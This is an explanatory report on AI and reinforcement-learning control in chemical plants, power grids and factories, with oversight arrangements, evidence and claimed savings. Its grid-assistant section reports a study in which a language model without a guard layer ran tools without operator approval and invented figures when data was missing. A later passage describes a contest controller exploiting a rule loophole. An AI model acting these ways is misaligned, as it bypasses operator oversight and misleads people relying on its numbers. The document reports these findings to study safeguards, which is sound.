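Azar and colleagues also proved limits on the long-run loss from such errors. For the standard methods, the worst-case loss is 2γ/(1 − γ)² times the largest error in any round. For dynamic policy programming, the same factor multiplies the average error, so random errors in different directions tend to cancel out. With γ = 0.95 the factor is 760, so the formula is more useful for comparing methods than for predicting how well a plant will run. Averaging also does not remove an error that always points the same way, such as when a simulator always underestimates how fast a column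 fills.

The basic rule needs a table with an entry for every state and action, and continuous sensor readings produce far too many states for that. Cui (2017), in *Practical Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Complex Robot Systems with High Dimensional States*, replaced the table with a kernel, a function k that scores how similar two situations are. Each situation z combines a set of readings with an action. The preference for a new situation is a weighted sum of its similarities to stored ones:

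Ψ(z) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(z, zᵢ), with α = (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

K contains the similarities among the stored situations, y contains the updated preferences that the learning rule assigns to them, and I is the identity matrix. The term σ² stops the fit from following noise too closely.

Storing every situation would soon make the calculation too slow, so Cui's algorithm adds one to the stored set only if the others represent it poorly. The test is whether

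δ = k(z,z) − k(z)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(z)

exceeds a threshold, where k(z) lists the similarities between z and the stored situations. Take a kernel that equals 1 for identical situations, and a set with only one stored situation. A newcomer with a similarity of 0.99 gives δ = 0.02 and adds almost nothing. One with a similarity of 0.3 gives δ = 0.91, and the algorithm keeps it.

The kernel method can require far less computation than a fixed grid. For a robot finger described by 12 numbers, Cui calculated that a grid with three points per dimension would need 531,441 functions and a matrix of more than two terabytes. With the kernel method, a robot hand learned to unscrew a bottle cap using 32 state variables and 625 possible actions.

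Controlling many valves is also difficult, because Cui's algorithm scores every possible action for every sample. If each valve has five possible moves, two valves have 25 joint actions and ten have 9,765,625. Factorisation treats each valve as a separate choice, which leaves 10 moves to score for two valves and 50 for ten. Each device can have its own agent, which learns independently but may observe the same sensors as the other agents and the settings they have chosen. However, agents that learn independently can miss a combination that helps only when two valves move together.

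### Tests before the plant

Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process*, tested an algorithm closely related to FKDPP, with a faster approximation of the kernel, on a commercial simulator of a whole chemical plant. Without being given a model, it learned a stable policy that raised output, and it performed comparably with a state-of-the-art model-based controller. Even in its developers' own simulation, then, its advantage was that it needed no model, rather than that it clearly outperformed model-based control.

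The same group then moved to real equipment. In *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control* (Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara, 2020), a controller using Cui's kernel algorithm had to hold the water in the lowest of three connected tanks at 30% of its height. Its only valve fed the top tank, so each move took a while to show at the bottom. Every two seconds the controller could change the valve opening by −3, −1, 0, +1 or +3 percentage points. Its reward was

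R = 0.1 × (30 − |L − 30|)

where L is the level in the lowest tank. Each trial began with that tank empty and lasted 200 steps. After 30 trials, about four hours in all, the controller brought the level to within 5% of the target in 82 seconds. The PID controller took 208 seconds because it overshot.

But PID was more accurate once the level had settled, averaging 29.96%, almost exactly on target, compared with 31.4% for the learned controller. Takami and colleagues had tuned the PID loop with a classic method from 1942 that tends to produce overshoot, so a gentler tuning might have narrowed the gap in speed. When the learned controller read the sensors once per step instead of four times, it failed to settle reliably across ten repetitions of the experiment.

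### From simulator to closed loop

Cui designed FKDPP to learn on a real machine, without a simulator or prior knowledge. It starts by taking random actions, which do little harm in a tank of water, but no operator would allow them on a column full of butadiene. Yokogawa and the Yokkaichi plant's staff therefore built a dynamic simulator from plant data and trained FKDPP in it.

The project began in August 2020 with a subsidy from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, when JSR Corporation still owned the plant. Because of the pandemic, the two teams did not meet in person until the final debriefing. They held weekly meetings online, and Yokogawa's engineers commented daily on data from the plant.

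After the controller had trained on the simulator, engineers checked its behaviour against plant data and their own knowledge of the process. They reviewed its actions, including how safe they were and how much energy they were likely to save. If the engineers couldn't easily explain the actions, or if the benefit was unclear, they sent the controller back for more training. This test is demanding and may exclude good strategies that engineers don't understand.

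For the next six months the system ran in advisory mode on the real column. It proposed valve openings, and operators reviewed them and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. This was slow, but it let the team compare the AI's proposals with the column's behaviour while a person still decided each move. Sakura credits this period with reducing risk and helping operators trust the model. Google had also moved from recommendations to direct control.

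The AI received authority to act only after that, and fixed rules limited its commands. The existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and Sakura said that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Operators could switch the AI off and return to normal DCS operation at any time.

Switching back to the conventional system is harder here than in a data centre, because operators must then make adjustments by hand, which they now have little chance to practise.

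### Thirty-five days, then four years

In the first long run, from January 17 to February 21, 2022, the AI controlled the valves for 35 days without a manual takeover, and the column produced no off-specification butadiene. At their old pace, operators would have made about 3,360 rounds of adjustments in that time. According to Yokogawa, rain and snow changed the air temperature sharply during the test.

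Uneasy operators called one manager several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. They could have stopped it themselves but called first, so in practice they had less authority than the design implied. They evidently left it on, since no one took over from the AI during the run. The manager says operators have since become comfortable with the system, and a colleague adds that staff learn new techniques by watching it.

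After a maintenance shutdown, the test resumed in April 2022 and continued for almost a year. Outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C between winter and summer, and the composition of the feed changed daily. Yokogawa reports that levels stayed stable throughout and that steam use was 40% lower than under manual control. On March 30, 2023, the two companies announced that ENEOS Materials would formally adopt the system. By September 2026 it had been in routine use for more than four years, and Sakura reported no model-related problems in that time.

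Yokogawa's accounts of what happened at the 2022 shutdown differ. In its adoption announcement, the company said the same AI model could remain in use after modifications to the plant, and presented this as a sign of robustness. Its later case study describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022 and drew on data from the first run. Both could be true if the old model still worked but engineers chose to replace it. The 35-day run and the year-long test probably involved different versions, so the four years are better evidence that the method works with maintenance than that one controller can run unchanged.

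When the case study appeared, the model kept the level within about 5% of its target, and staff were still working to get it within 2%. If a new version fell short, they could reinstall the current one.

### What the 40% measures

The 40% reduction is relative to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, according to a footnote to Yokogawa's announcement. This baseline excludes steam used elsewhere in the plant and may exclude some of the column's own steam. If level control had accounted for half of the column's steam, for example, the column's total use would have fallen by 20%. The equal cut in carbon dioxide is the same saving converted into emissions, so it adds no independent evidence.

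ENEOS and Yokogawa give the result as a percentage, but not the tonnes of steam or the amount of butadiene produced. They also don't explain how they allowed for differences in weather, feed and production between the manual and AI periods. A column may recover too slowly to switch control methods daily, as Luo and colleagues did in their cooling trials, but alternating the methods in longer blocks would have given a fairer comparison than measuring before and after.

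Even an exact measurement of the saving would not show how much of it came from learning. An operator who visits two valves every 15 minutes, between other tasks, will sensibly use more steam than necessary so that the level stays safe until the next visit. Any automatic controller that responded more often could reduce that excess. Staff had tried conventional methods without success, which is real evidence in favour of the AI, but neither company describes those attempts in detail or reports a trial of a newer model-based controller on the same column. That missing comparison matters more because a model-based controller did about as well in the simulation by Zhu and colleagues.

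The evidence that the system is reliable is stronger than the evidence for the 40% figure. ENEOS loses money if the column makes bad product, and it has kept the system running for years after the subsidised trial. But its account comes mainly through Yokogawa's publicity, and one column with two valves is a small sample for judging rare failures. One employee said he had "100%" confidence in the controller, which suggests he was satisfied with it but doesn't measure how often it fails.

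The claim to a "world first" is less well supported. For the 2022 run, Yokogawa relied on its own market survey, limited to AI that directly changes manipulated variables in chemical plants. The claim depends on the restriction to chemical plants, because Google's AI had been controlling industrial cooling equipment since 2018. For the formal adoption in 2023, Yokogawa cited a search of publicly available material by IoT Analytics, a market-research firm. Such a search can't find controllers that haven't been made public, and companies often don't disclose how they run their processes. The claim to the first long-term operation also uses Yokogawa's own definition of "autonomous control AI". Yokkaichi may well have been first, but the project is important even if it wasn't.

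### Several agents at the Fadhili gas plant

The second major installation is larger and less well documented. Yokogawa (2025) announced in October 2025 that several coordinated FKDPP agents were directly controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant. Raw natural gas can contain hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide, which form acids in water. A plant removes these gases by washing the natural gas with an amine solution that absorbs them, then heating it with steam to release them so that the solution can be reused. Too little amine leaves the natural gas impure, while too much wastes steam and the electricity used for pumping.

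These steps affect one another because the amine solution that leaves the heating stage returns to wash more gas. One agent could save steam by heating the solution less and leave another with solution that absorbs poorly, so the agents need to coordinate. Yokogawa does not publish how they coordinate at Fadhili, how many agents there are, or which valves and set points they control.

The Saudi rollout followed the same pattern as the one at Yokkaichi. Yokogawa built a simulator, trained the agents there and assessed their reliability before connecting them to the plant's DCS. It then extended their control to one part of the unit after another, in three phases, until they ran the core process. Engineer Live's *AI agency* adds that engineers used the simulator to test the agents against many kinds of disturbance, and that the plant kept its existing interlocks. Neither account mentions operators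 entering the AI's values by hand, as they did for six months at Yokkaichi.

Initial results at Fadhili were a 10% to 15% cut in amine and steam use and about 5% less power use, with far fewer manual interventions. Yokogawa's chief executive said the results had already exceeded expectations, although the detailed evaluation was still under way. The announcement doesn't give the measurement period or the control method used for comparison. Fadhili's steam saving is a smaller percentage than the 40% at Yokkaichi, but the two percentages have different denominators. Because the Saudi agents control the core of a unit instead of two valves that people had been adjusting by hand, a confirmed 10% cut there could save far more steam in total.

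At Fadhili, a second company has accepted the method for a different process, with several agents at once. This addresses the concern that the method might have worked at Yokkaichi only because the column there was unusual. But the evidence comes from the same supplier, and the figures date from early operation, when engineers tend to watch a new system closely.

### Taking the method to other sites

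Yokogawa has tried to turn FKDPP into a standard product by launching a version for its edge controllers, small industrial computers installed close to the equipment, with optional consulting and training (Yokogawa, 2023). In 2025 FKDPP won a Vaaler Award for innovations in chemical processing. According to Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes*, entries had to be on sale in the United States, and engineers judged them on significance, novelty and breadth of application. The award shows industry interest in the product, but not how many plants use it.

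At Yokkaichi, employees hoped to apply the system to polymerisation, the later stage that turns butadiene into rubber, and expected this to be difficult. Younger colleagues at a workshop suggested more uses for the system than the organiser had expected. Sakura's 2026 talk was still mainly about the original column.

Each new process needs a good deal of engineering, because someone has to build a simulator, choose a reward and set the limits. Takamitsu Matsubara, the Nara professor who helped to develop FKDPP, calls reward design the key to reinforcement learning, and attributes the stable operation at Yokkaichi to the process knowledge built into the reward. Cui's version also has at least seven parameters to set, including η and the threshold for storing samples. The developers designed another algorithm to reduce this burden. *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning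 for large-scale process control* (Zhu, Takami and colleagues, 2022) describes a method, tested on the vinyl acetate process, that keeps improving even with poorly chosen parameters.

*From Automation to Autonomy AI Driven Process Control* (2026), a slide presentation by the supplier, Yokogawa, puts the typical cost of implementing industrial AI at $500,000 to $2 million and describes the returns as unclear. It also reports that teams on 78% of projects to build digital twins, which are simulations of particular plants, cite data integration as a major obstacle. Neither figure is specific to FKDPP, but Yokkaichi and Fadhili each needed their own simulator before the AI could control a valve.

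## Automatic control and AI assistants in power-grid control rooms

Automatic systems on power grids already adjust generators, cut back production and reroute supply without operator action. Almost all of them follow rules or models that engineers wrote rather than learning from data. Control rooms use machine learning mainly to advise operators. The newest assistants use language models to run studies on a simulated copy of the grid, while people keep control of the real switches.

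### What grids do without an operator

Automatic generation control, which keeps an area in balance, recalculates a figure called the area control error every few seconds. Leaving out minor corrections, the North American formula is

ACE = (Nₐ − Nₛ) − 10B(Fₐ − Fₛ)

where N is the area's net export in megawatts, F is frequency in hertz, and the subscripts a and s mark actual and scheduled values. B is a negative number, in megawatts per 0.1 hertz, that sets how much help the area owes the wider grid when frequency drifts. Suppose an area should export 500 megawatts (MW) but exports 450, the frequency is 59.98 hertz and B is −100. The error is −50 − 20, or −70 MW, so the software signals selected power stations to raise their output.

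Batteries now provide some of this control. In France, they cover 40% to 50% of the primary reserve, the power that must arrive within 30 seconds of an imbalance, according to the transmission system operator RTE (2025). Like the governors on power stations, they respond to grid frequency using a fixed formula rather than AI.

Pre-programmed emergency schemes act only when specific failures occur. Engineers work out in advance which failures would overload which lines and store a response to each. When a relay detects one of those failures, the scheme sends the stored command, such as an order to cut a generator's output, before a dispatcher could respond.

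Slides from RTE (2018) illustrate the benefit of such a scheme. Local generators can produce 40 MW, nearby customers use 2 MW, and two lines can each carry up to 15 MW out of the area. If one line fails, the generators must cut output to 17 MW to avoid overloading the other.

| Protection against losing a line | Output with both lines working | Output after one line fails |
|---|---|---|
| Limit set in advance | 17 MW | 17 MW |
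| Automatic cut | 32 MW | 17 MW |
| Automatic scheme with a battery | 40 MW, of which the battery absorbs 8 | 40 MW, of which the battery absorbs 23 |

Generators can sell nearly twice as much power on an ordinary day because their output is cut automatically if a line fails, rather than held down in advance. Until it is full, the battery stores the power they still can't sell.

Local distribution networks can also isolate a fault and restore supply around it. Suppose a tree brings down the middle of a neighbourhood line. The breaker at the substation trips, and everyone on the line loses power. Sensors that detected the surge of current show which two switches the fault lies between. Software opens both switches, recloses the breaker to restore power to customers between the substation and the fault, and connects those beyond it to a neighbouring line if that line has spare capacity. According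 to Mulligan's *The power grid is breaking. Can it fix itself?*, this often takes seconds, whereas operators working remotely need minutes to hours to diagnose the fault and reroute power. A crew still has to repair the broken section. The software needs only a wiring diagram, some measurements and a set of rules, so it too can work without machine learning.

### RTE's zone controllers

RTE's New Adaptive Zonal Automaton (NAZA) has broader authority than an emergency scheme. It continuously monitors the lines in one zone and keeps correcting overloads, whatever their cause. *New Zonal Adaptive Automaton (NAZA)* (Parisot, 2025) places it between two older layers of control: substation protection below, which acts in milliseconds, and the central control room above, which works over minutes to days and supplies NAZA's set points. Each NAZA controller acts within seconds on the 63 and 90 kilovolt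 lines in an area of about ten substations.

RTE wants these controllers because wind and solar farms rarely produce at full power. It now builds some lines too small to carry the farms' maximum output, and pays producers when it has to curtail their output. *Development of a smart electricity grid* (2025), a report by the French energy regulator CRE, cites RTE's estimate that this approach saved about €1.8 billion of investment between 2021 and 2024, while curtailment cost about €15 million a year. Those figures cover the whole planning method, not the controllers alone.

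NAZA uses model predictive control. *Robust MPC for temperature management on electrical transmission lines*, a 2018 simulation study of a zone in western France, adds a correction to the usual cycle. From the power flow and temperature of the lines it protects, the controller works out the best planned action u* and the planned state x* that goes with it, and applies

u = u* + K(x − x*)

where x is the measured state and K is a fixed matrix. The second term pulls the real lines back towards the plan when a forecast turns out wrong. The simulated version could use a 15 MW battery and curtail output at two sites.

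Within its zone, NAZA can manage batteries, renewable output and the network's topology (which lines and substation sections connect to each other), according to *Certification of MPC-based zonal controller security properties using accuracy-aware machine learning proxies* (Houdouin, Ruiz and colleagues, 2024). Curtailing renewable output is the best-documented use. CRE describes the installed controllers as devices that temporarily reduce renewable production, and its count doesn't show how many may also switch lines. RTE tested the battery function in an experiment called Ringo, according to *Projects for Digital Flexibilities to Optimize the Existing and Future Physical Infrastructure* (Ogasawara, Ohno and colleagues, 2026), which also describes a Japanese system that curtails renewables automatically.

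The controllers are in routine use. CRE counted 3 at the end of 2022 and 15 at the end of 2024. It set targets of 10 more in 2025, 10 in 2026, and 15 each in 2027 and 2028. Meeting every target would bring the total to 65 by the end of 2028.

NAZA therefore acts within set limits without approval, but it doesn't learn. Machine learning comes in when Houdouin and colleagues, who work at RTE, try to establish how safe the controller is. They want the probability that it will prevent every overload across a range of weather conditions. Only extreme conditions threaten the lines, so random simulation wastes most of its effort on easy cases. If the controller failed in one scenario out of 1,000, estimating that rate to within 10% at 95% confidence would take about

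1.96² × 0.999 / (0.001 × 0.1²) ≈ 384,000 simulations

Houdouin and colleagues train a statistical model to predict the result of each simulation and estimate how uncertain that prediction is. If a prediction that a scenario is safe or unsafe is nearly certain, they accept it. Otherwise they run the simulation and add the result to the training data. They tested the method on a small network with constant demand, where the controller could only curtail production. RTE was therefore installing controllers while its researchers were still developing a way to quantify their reliability.

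Communication is another weak point, because the controllers read measurements and send curtailment orders over RTE's existing remote-control network. *Use of co-simulation for zonal congestion management systems* (2026) describes two simulation platforms for testing whether that network is good enough.

### How an AI assistant handles a request

Language models are unreliable at arithmetic, so designers of grid assistants generally leave calculations to conventional software. In *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, Picault and Goubet (2026) of RTE propose an assistant for the studies that engineers run before making operating or planning decisions.

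Suppose an engineer asks what would happen if a certain line failed. A planning agent breaks the question into steps and shows them to the engineer. If the engineer agrees, another agent loads a model of the network, selects the failure to test and runs pypowsybl, RTE's grid simulator. The simulator solves the power flow (the voltage at each point and the flow on each line) and lists the limits that the failure would breach. The agent summarises the list. The engineer checks the summary and may change the assumptions and ask for another run.

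The agents have 34 tools for tasks like these. Some tools modify a copy of the network held in the computer's memory, but none change the network itself. The connecting software keeps this copy between steps, because a study modifies the same network many times, and filters long results to fit within the language model's input limit. Picault and Goubet have run preliminary tests on standard test networks and on models as large as RTE's real grid, but they have not yet measured how often the assistant gets a study right.

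Other tools recommend ways to reroute power. European electricity markets largely ignore the limits of lines inside each pricing zone, as *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026) explains, so trading can produce schedules that the grid can't carry. Operators forecast this congestion a day ahead and again during the day. They can relieve it by switching lines, changing the output of particular power stations (redispatch), or buying and selling power to offset the flow that causes it (countertrading). Redispatch and countertrading are expensive, while switching existing equipment costs almost nothing.

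A rerouting tool starts with the forecast of generation and demand. It tries different ways of connecting the lines at a substation, calculates the power flows for each, and lists the ones that remove an overload. The operator chooses one, and the command goes out through the ordinary SCADA system.

Siemens Energy is leading a US project, "From Static to Adaptive Grids: Autonomous Topology Control at Scale", on a system that would rank switching options by risk, technical limits and operators' preferences. Despite the word "autonomous" in the title, operators would review each recommendation before anyone acted on it, according to POWER, a trade magazine. The project is one of 278 that the US Department of Energy announced in July 2026 under its Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to science and energy. Another award went to the Electric Power Research Institute for an agent-based system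 for distribution networks. Nearly all the awards are for Phase I, which tests whether an idea deserves more funding.

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) and Amazon Web Services began a partnership in 2026 to develop AI tools that help grid operators during storms, wildfires and attacks. The tools combine machine learning with explicit knowledge of grid physics, which is meant to reduce the false statements that language models produce. AZoM, a science news site, reports that PNNL will test them on different scenarios in its own operations centre. The tools could, for example, advise which areas to disconnect when a fire threatens, though operators would still make the decision.

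In 2025 the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's grid, announced a trial of Genie, a generative-AI tool from the software company OATI that searches and analyses reports of equipment outages. Engineers had been scanning these reports by hand before calculating how each outage would affect supply. If the tool misses an outage, engineers won't calculate its effect.

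Chinese researchers have trained a language model called GAIA specifically for dispatch, the work of deciding which power stations run and at what output. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) compares grid assistants and lists GAIA as having neither a connection to a measured transmission grid nor a way to issue structured commands to other software. The published version of GAIA therefore can't switch grid equipment, but the comparison doesn't show what Chinese grid companies allow their own dispatch software to do.

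| System | What it does | Who issues the command to equipment | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAZA | Curtails renewable output; no learning | The controller | Routine use |
| California's outage-report tool | Searches and analyses reports | Operators | Trial, announced in 2025 |
| RTE's study assistant | Sets up and runs simulations | Nobody; it works on a model | Research |
| MapElites switching optimiser | Proposes ways to reroute power | Operators | Research |
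| Siemens Energy project | Ranks switching options | Operators | Research, Phase I |
| PNNL and Amazon tools | Sort data and support decisions | Operators | Research |
| GAIA | Performs dispatch tasks as a language model | No link to equipment | Research |

### What happened when researchers removed the safeguards

Mylonas and colleagues also built an assistant of their own and measured how much its safety depended on the language model. They connected the model to a digital twin of the Greek transmission grid with 35 connection points and 46 lines, which takes in historical measurements. Between the two they placed a layer of ordinary software that enforces four rules:

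- Only tools on an approved list may run.
- A request may use no more than a fixed number of steps, normally five.
- An action with side effects needs an operator's approval.
- Every number in an answer must come from the grid software or the request itself.

When an operator asks to simulate the loss of a line, the language model names a tool and fills in its settings. The layer checks both, then stops because this tool needs approval. The operator sees a prompt with a single-use code that expires after five minutes and works only for that user, session, tool and settings. If the operator approves, the simulator runs and the layer labels its results F1, F2 and so on. The model writes its answer using these labels, and the layer fills in the values, units and times. If the model writes a number itself, the layer withholds the answer and shows a standard summary instead.

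The researchers wrote 118 tasks, including requests with missing data and attempts to trick the model. They ran the full set five times with Mistral-Nemo, a small model with 12 billion parameters. The assistant succeeded in 93.7% of the 590 runs, and all four rules held in every run. They then ran the set three times with each of four models, for 1,416 runs. Success rates ranged from 89.8% to 94.1%, and the rules again held in every run.

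A perfect record doesn't prove a perfect system. After n runs without a failure, the lowest success rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence is

0.05^(1/n)

which is 99.79% for 1,416 runs. A failure in about one run out of 470 would still be compatible with the evidence. Mylonas and colleagues add that the figure applies only to their fixed set of tasks, many of which resemble each other.

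When the same language model was tested without the layer, nothing stopped it from using a tool, and all 45 runs that needed approval went ahead without it. Only 39.2% of the answers that contained a response had fully supported numbers, and the model invented values in all 30 runs where data was missing. It still chose the right tool 95.2% of the time, compared with 96.8% with the layer.

The 45 out of 45 result is not very surprising, because the approval step was the only part of the software that required permission. Removing the layer also removed labels and summaries that had helped the model report numbers correctly. In a separate test that removed only the summaries and the final check on numbers, 9 of 132 answers contained unsupported values. The study is strong evidence for putting limits in separate software, but weaker evidence about how often an unprotected model produces unsupported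 information.

The stakes were also low, because the actions that needed approval were a line-outage simulation and two forecasts. An unauthorised run could waste computing time but couldn't cut off anyone's power. The test software approved every proposal automatically, so the study didn't measure whether people notice a bad one. In three runs, the model asked to simulate the loss of one line when the request had named two. In 11 of 310 routine runs, it picked the wrong data or settings, such as solar output when the question was about wind. The number in such an answer is real and correctly labelled, but an operator in a hurry could easily misread it. Mylonas and colleagues plan to test this with operators next.

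### Why competition winners don't run real grids

Researchers have been training reinforcement-learning (RL) agents to run simulated grids since at least 2019, when the Learning to Run a Power Network contests began. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) describes annual contests until 2023, and a related one took place in 2026. An agent typically runs a grid for a simulated week in five-minute steps, making 2,016 decisions. It may switch lines, reconfigure substations, change generation or use batteries. In the 2026 contest, a line disconnects if it stays overloaded for more than three steps, or immediately if it carries more than twice its limit. A simulated opponent also disconnects lines. The simulation ends early if the grid collapses.

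#### Too many ways to switch

A substation usually has two busbars, the conductors that lines and generators connect to. There are 2^d ways to divide d connections between the busbars, or 2^(d−1) if arrangements that differ only by swapping the two busbars count as one. Five connections give 16 arrangements, and fifteen give 16,384. The grid in the 2022 contest had 118 substations and more than 70,000 possible substation actions, according to *Think Twice, Act Once* (2025). Two actions in a row give about 4.9 billion combinations.

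Entrants simplified the problem by deleting duplicate arrangements, training on easier tasks first and letting the agent act only when a line was close to its limit. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) describes an agent that chose from about 2,000 actions. Its neural network alone kept the grid running for 50% of the simulated steps, compared with 19% for doing nothing. That rose to 65% when the agent simulated the 25 actions the neural network ranked highest before choosing one. An agent using conventional redispatch and curtailment reached 74.5%, but it adjusted an average of 988 MW per step, while switching needed no such adjustment.

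A short list of actions works well on average, but an unusual emergency may call for an action that somebody deleted from the list.

The best evidence that these contests don't require learning comes from the 2026 edition. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller with no learned decision rule that completed 189 of 208 test weeks. It uses approximate formulas to propose actions, simulates each one ten minutes ahead, and picks the one with the lowest combined cost of congestion, curtailment and redispatch. In 99% of cases it decided within 0.77 seconds. Krame Kadurha and colleagues had tried adding learned components to earlier versions and found no detectable benefit. Models trained to predict which actions would survive a future failure scored 0.57 to 0.61 on a scale where random guessing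 scores 0.5. They caution that this result covers only the models they tried.

#### Rare events and imperfect simulators

The same controller exploited a rule that prevented the opponent from attacking a region if one of the lines on its target list was already disconnected. The controller kept one such line out of service in each region. Across 764 practice runs, this cut attacks from 2,378 to 62 and raised completed weeks from 679 to 706. Krame Kadurha and colleagues disclose the trick and warn that a different attacker could exploit the missing lines. Disconnecting lines also wouldn't prevent a storm from damaging the grid. This controller's designers found the loophole, but an RL agent may find one by trial and error, and its owners may not notice until the agent operates in conditions where the loophole doesn't exist.

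The controller failed in 19 of the 208 contest weeks. This rate doesn't predict how often it would fail on a real grid, because the contest schedules an attack on each region about every 32 hours. But the result falls far short of the evidence that an operator would need. By the formula that Mylonas and colleagues used, a controller would have to run for about 1,560 consecutive weeks without a failure to show with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in ten years. A computer can simulate that many weeks, but it is hard to make sure that they contain the right rare events in realistic combinations and that the simulator handles them correctly. Houdouin and colleagues faced a version of this problem with a controller that covers one small zone and doesn't learn.

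RL agents on a transmission grid also can't make up for a poor simulator by experimenting on the real system, because a bad experiment could start a chain of line failures. BCOOLER did try uncertain settings on a working cooling plant, but a bad experiment there would have made a building warm. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents for power systems and three other fields, found no safety guarantees that hold when conditions change and no standard way to test whether an agent is trustworthy.

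#### Effects on other companies' grids

Power doesn't stop at the edge of a company's network. When an operator disconnects line e, the flow on another line ℓ becomes approximately

f′ = f + L × fₑ

where f is the old flow on line ℓ, fₑ is the flow that line e was carrying, and L is a factor that depends on the layout of the network. Suppose line e carries 200 MW, and L is 0.25 for a line in the neighbouring country. That line's flow rises by 50 MW. If it was carrying 180 MW and has a limit of 220, an action that solved a problem on one side of the border has created an overload on the other.

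Links between national grids matter in daily operation. In its review of grid security in 2024, RTE (2025) reported that new patterns of cross-border trade could send power through France to other countries. An agent trained only on the French grid would be poor at predicting how its actions affect Germany or Spain, and its owner couldn't accept the resulting risk on behalf of those countries.

NAZA avoids much of this difficulty by solving local problems with local actions, on lines well below the voltage of the main transmission grid. RTE still has to coordinate it with Enedis, which runs most of France's distribution network and is introducing its own system for curtailing wind and solar farms. CRE gave the two companies until January 1, 2026 to make the systems compatible.

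## Industrial copilots and AI agents in factories and plants

An industrial copilot is a language-model assistant that answers questions, explains alarms or writes control code for plant staff. Suppliers usually call software an "agent" if it works through the steps of a task without waiting for a question at each one. Most of these products work in advisory mode, like the assistants in grid control rooms. But some suppliers now describe agents that a factory may allow to change settings, and controller code written by a copilot affects the equipment for as long as the code runs.

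### From an alarm to a work order

A language model has general knowledge of pumps and valves but no records from a particular plant. Designers supply these through retrieval, in which software searches the plant's documents and databases for material related to a question and adds it to the model's input. Unity's *The Reasoning Layer* describes someone asking why line 3 stopped. The model reads the alarm state, identifies the affected component, finds the troubleshooting section of the manual and highlights the component on a 3D screen.

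The readings pass through several layers before reaching the model. In a Siemens architecture, computers near the machines collect them, and the company's SCADA software, WinCC OA, combines them for the whole factory. A server then passes them to a commercial model such as Claude or Gemini using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting language models to other software. These connectors can carry commands as well as readings, so the owner has to configure the connector to block commands if the assistant is only meant to give advice.

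In an invented example, a pump draws liquid from the bottom of a distillation column. The flow sensor at its outlet reads low, and the DCS raises an alarm. The copilot collects the last few hours of flow, pressure and motor current, along with the pump's alarm history and manual. The same pattern appeared in March, when a technician found a clogged strainer at the pump's inlet. The copilot reports a probable blockage and recommends switching to the standby pump. The operator looks at the trends, agrees, and starts the standby pump from the DCS screen.

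An agent can check the maintenance system for an open work order on the pump, the inventory for a new gasket and the schedule for a free technician. TechTarget describes industrial agents using these kinds of records. The agent then drafts a work order, and a supervisor approves it. A technician still has to isolate the pump, clean the strainer and record what was wrong. The copilot can retrieve that record the next time the alarm sounds.

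A copilot can therefore give bad advice if the records it uses are wrong or incomplete. Sundeep Ravande, who runs the software supplier Innovapptive, warns in TechTarget's *Agentic industrial AI and the indispensable connected worker* that staff may have entered information after the fact or kept it on paper. If the technician in March had also replaced a worn part without recording it, the copilot would recommend only part of the repair and cite a genuine record in support.

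Good advice can also become wrong if it arrives too late. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) discusses agents that troubleshoot industrial drives, the electronics that set a motor's speed. The machine's state can change during the diagnosis, so a recommendation to restart may arrive after restarting has become unsafe.

### What suppliers have announced and what plants have installed

Emerson, a US automation company, announced five AI agents in July 2026 for Ovation, its control system for power and water plants. The agents only give advice. Automation World says they work "autonomously in the background", which refers to how they monitor the plant. One agent ranks and summarises alarms during an alarm flood, when hundreds go off together. Another gives guidance on control sequences, a third predicts equipment failures, and a fourth looks for root causes. The fifth finds control loops that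 oscillate or are poorly tuned, and sends recommendations to engineers for review. Emerson planned to launch the agents in phases from autumn 2026.

The French automation and energy company Schneider Electric went further in October 2026, announcing agents with the chipmaker NVIDIA and the server maker HPE. Chemical Processing reports that the agents are meant to "recommend or initiate corrective actions", while staff stay in control of critical decisions. "Initiate" could mean anything from opening a maintenance ticket to changing a set point. The first applications are control-system monitoring, cybersecurity and energy saving. Kiến Thức's *Schneider Electric bắt tay NVIDIA phát triển AI tự xử lý sự cố*, a Vietnamese news report, adds that the agents can check the result of a correction, and that the companies have published no figures for savings.

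CMPC Chile, a pulp and paper producer cited in the announcement, has used Schneider's monitoring system for three years to track the health and availability of its control systems. This installation does not include the new agents, though the companies say they could build on it. CMPC's experience is therefore evidence that Schneider can monitor a working plant, but not yet that its agents can safely make corrections in one.

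Sight Machine, a US supplier of manufacturing software, has described the clearest route from advice to control. In a trade fair preview in April, Sight Machine (2026) said its agents would start by analysing and recommending, and manufacturers could then let them "directly control specific settings or steps" as they proved reliable. When it launched a new version of its platform in June, Sight Machine (2026) described a more cautious arrangement, in which agents investigate and propose while process experts validate and approve. The option to give agents control does not show that any factory has done so.

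Newer entrants mostly sell tools for diagnosing problems. Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations* describes four agents, launched in September 2026, that learn how thousands of measurements normally move together. They are supposed to find problems before the ordinary alarms do and help staff resolve them.

| Product | Authority described | Status |
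|---|---|---|
| Siemens' architecture | "Insights and automation", with no specific commands named | Published design |
| Emerson's Ovation agents | Recommend | Announced July 2026, launch planned for autumn |
| Schneider, NVIDIA and HPE agents | Recommend or initiate corrections | Announced October 2026 |
| Sight Machine's preview | Recommend, then control specific settings if the manufacturer allows it | Previewed April 2026 |
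| Sight Machine's new platform | Propose, with approval by experts | Launched June 2026 |
| ControlRooms' agents | Detect faults and help staff resolve them | Launched September 2026 |

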